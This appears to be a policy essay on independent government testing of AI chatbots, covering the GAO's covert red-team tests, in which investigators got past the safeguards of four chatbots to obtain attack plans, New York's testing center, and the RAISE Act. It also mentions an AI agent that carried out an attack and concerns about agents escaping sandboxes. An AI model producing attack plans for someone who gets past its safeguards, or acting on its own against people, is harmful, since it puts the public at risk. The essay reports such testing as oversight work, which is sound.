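Developers have a stronger case on trade secrets. A model's weights can be worth billions, and each place that stores a copy is another target for thieves. Under the EU regulation, outside experts must keep information confidential and maintain proper security, and developers can challenge an expert's independence. The Commission can also test a model on the developer's own computers, which would usually be safer than copying the weights. It would be sensible to demand a copy only when a test requires one.

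Political misuse is a problem in both systems, but in different ways. In China, political control is one of the stated purposes of the tests, so a chatbot can fail for criticizing the government. A company can't easily separate user-safety checks from those that protect the Communist Party.

The EU's rules don't set a political test for chatbots' answers, but the Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade with Washington. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. The Commission has also sent requests to Chinese companies, and developers can challenge fines in court.

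American pressure could also make the Commission too cautious, although it did fine Google €890 million under a different technology law in July. The courts are better at protecting a company from an unjustified fine than at protecting the public when the Commission fails to open a case. Benifei has therefore asked the Commission to guarantee the AI Office operational independence and more technical staff.

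## Government tests made without the companies' cooperation

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot that is already on sale, so government bodies don't need the company's permission. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested four of the most popular chatbots. In November, New York State launched a university center to test advanced models independently.

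### Four chatbots, one test each

The GAO had previously relied on what developers told it. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes developers' common practices and the weaknesses they acknowledged, including that their models might be open to attack despite monitoring. For the new tests, investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked the GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI.

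The investigators used surveys and web traffic data to pick four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

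The safeguards on all four platforms worked at first, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing per platform. They then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. In its report, published on November 18, the GAO judged the plans largely viable.

The GAO meant by this that the information could help someone plan an attack, not that the attack would succeed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* lists several mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date that didn't match any scheduled event. Kevin Walsh, the GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that the two bombing plans were "free of hallucinations". This is hard to reconcile with the wrong date, because Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First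 Lock* reports that only the bombing plans gave exact dates.

### What the tests can establish

Anthropic objected that the GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, had tested the products at a single point in time, and couldn't compare the platforms. The GAO agreed on all three points.

When a platform fails its only trial, the 95% Wilson interval for its true failure rate runs from 21% to 100%. A chatbot that fails almost every time and one that fails a quarter of the time could both produce this result. The GAO would have needed roughly 20 sessions per platform to have a good chance of distinguishing a 90% failure rate from a 50% one. At up to 12 hours a session, that is up to 240 hours per platform.

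The small number of trials matters much less for the GAO's main finding, because one success is enough to show that a determined user could get past a platform's safeguards that spring.

The tests are weaker evidence of how much the chatbots would help a terrorist. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes the GAO's view that the details "were not novel" but that the platforms took hours to complete plans that could have taken weeks or months. The GAO didn't measure any time saved, and Anthropic pointed out that the tests had no baseline, such as a group of people with only an ordinary search engine. The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

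The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. The distinction matters because a novice might not have known what to ask or which answers to trust.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its policies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* also reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had produced those three responses.

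By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT followed its policies about 99% of the time, yet the GAO got what it wanted. A low failure rate per prompt gives little protection against a persistent user. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sent 300 prompts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

OpenAI's repeat test has a similar weakness. It shows that the old prompts no longer worked, but an investigator testing the new model would have tried different ones.

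The other companies also said their products had improved since the spring. Google noted that the GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that its moderation varies by account type and that it considers paid American accounts, which the GAO used, less risky than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but a terrorist in the United States could also pay for a subscription.

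Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it couldn't verify the findings. In an October letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

The GAO left its prompts and methods out of the report so that others couldn't copy them. It also concealed which platform produced which plan. This avoids an unfair ranking, but customers can't use the report to choose a safer chatbot.

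Private organizations also test chatbots without the companies' cooperation. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published tests of ten chatbots in which they posed as 13-year-olds planning violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so in almost every exchange. The testers collected more than 700 responses, enough to identify the worst performers. The GAO ran fewer trials, but it was able to have a bomb squad commander check its results, and all four companies responded to it in writing.

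### New York's testing center

Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research on November 10, saying the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". The center is at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York, but its more than 80 scientists will stay at their own institutions around the state. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), they will evaluate the safety and security of the most advanced models and develop tools and standards for testing. They will also study biosecurity and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system obeys a rule. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, one of the two interim directors, wants to find out whether such methods can stop agents from escaping their sandboxes.

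The center started with $55 million, more than five times the US center's regular annual budget. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and SUNY provided $25 million. The comparison makes the New York center look better funded than it is, because the $55 million isn't an annual budget and the center will also do research in areas such as medicine. Its 80 scientists presumably have other research and students to look after, so they aren't equivalent to 80 full-time testers.

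Computing power should be less of a problem. The center can use Empire AI, a $500 million computing project for the state's researchers. About $340 million of that is public and $160 million private, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026). Secunda, the center's lead donor, also chairs Empire AI's board and so has a say in the center's main source of computing.

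The biggest limit is access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies make public, which rules out unreleased models. It can run open-weight models on Empire AI's computers, but it can test closed ones only through the service the developer sells. It could ask for earlier access, as the UK institute does, but a developer could refuse.

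### What the RAISE Act will require

New York is also about to require more disclosure. Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after a dispute with legislators over how far to weaken it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the final version largely follows California's law, but legislators got some of their demands. These include a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

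New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places extra duties on "large" ones, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* and Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describe the main duties listed below. DIGIT, an office within New York's financial regulator, receives the reports.

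| What the company must disclose | Which developers | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Large | The public | Always available, reviewed at least once a year |
| A transparency report on a new or substantially changed model | All frontier developers | The public | By the day of release |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | DIGIT, or public safety authorities in an emergency | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
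| A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | DIGIT | Every three months |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The quarterly summaries may be the most valuable of these, because a company can use a model internally for months before customers get it. The summaries could give the state some warning about a model that the state's own scientists can't test. But the company writes them, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes the safety reports that developers file with states as confidential.

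The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also has a gap, because it starts when a company determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has happened. One of Anthropic's agents carried out an attack in January 2026 that the company didn't discover until August. Even if the act had been in force and the attack had counted as critical, Anthropic wouldn't have had to report it for about seven months.

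The act doesn't require developers to give the state a model or to let anyone else test it. A large developer has to address outside evaluation in its published framework. However, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the act doesn't include the independent audits that Illinois will require from the same date. Companies also don't need the state's approval to release a model.

Companies can be fined for failing to report or for making false statements, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is about two days' sales, and for the largest developers it is trivial. A company that truthfully reported a dangerous model on the day it released it would not break these reporting rules.

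Still, the reports could help the center choose what to test. The center will work with DIGIT to review the companies' safety frameworks. If a framework describes a safeguard against biological misuse, for example, the scientists can try to defeat that safeguard in the released product and compare the result with the company's description. A false statement could lead to a penalty.

The federal government may try to stop the disclosures. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House told Spangler (2026) that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If a court struck down the RAISE Act, DIGIT would lose its reports, but the center could still test products on sale.

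### Access or freedom to publish

A tester that has an agreement with a developer gets more access but has to keep the developer's goodwill. The GAO, which didn't need that goodwill, chose the scenarios without consulting the companies, and they couldn't prepare for the tests. The companies could comment on the findings but couldn't block them.

Covert testing also covers the whole product as customers get it, including the systems that monitor users for suspicious activity. The UK institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards with account bans switched off, so the test couldn't show when an ordinary user would have lost access. The GAO could observe this directly, and found that one platform suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended.

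Two platforms deleted parts of the GAO investigators' chat histories, and the GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. A tester working with the company could have asked an engineer or read the logs.

Cooperation also makes repairs faster. OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day after the US center reported them in 2025, but Anthropic was still asking the GAO for details in October, months after the tests. Anthropic had told CyberScoop that deeper access lets government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. The company has reason to prefer partners to undercover auditors, but its record of repairs supports the claim.

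Covert testing of a closed model is a poor way to measure dangerous abilities, because the safeguards may hide what the model can do. It is much better for testing the safeguards themselves, since the tester faces the same ones a criminal would.

The GAO tested models from the spring but didn't publish its report until November, when OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6 Astra. Some of that time went into checking the plans and letting the companies reply, which made the report more reliable. But the findings came too late to affect the release of the models tested, and readers couldn't tell how well they applied to newer models.

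A state testing body can test both with and without a company's cooperation. The UK institute could test a model before release under its agreement with the developer, then buy ordinary accounts and test the product again without warning. The second test would show whether the promised safeguards had reached customers. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched without the institute's confirmation, needed such a check. The agreement would have to let the institute publish what it found as a customer. Even then, a company could retaliate by withholding its next model.

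The GAO made no recommendations, because it normally addresses them to government agencies and this report was about private products. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, plans an early hearing on AI safety and is considering a law to require more rigorous testing. If that law covered unreleased models, the audit would have helped future testers get the access that the GAO lacked.
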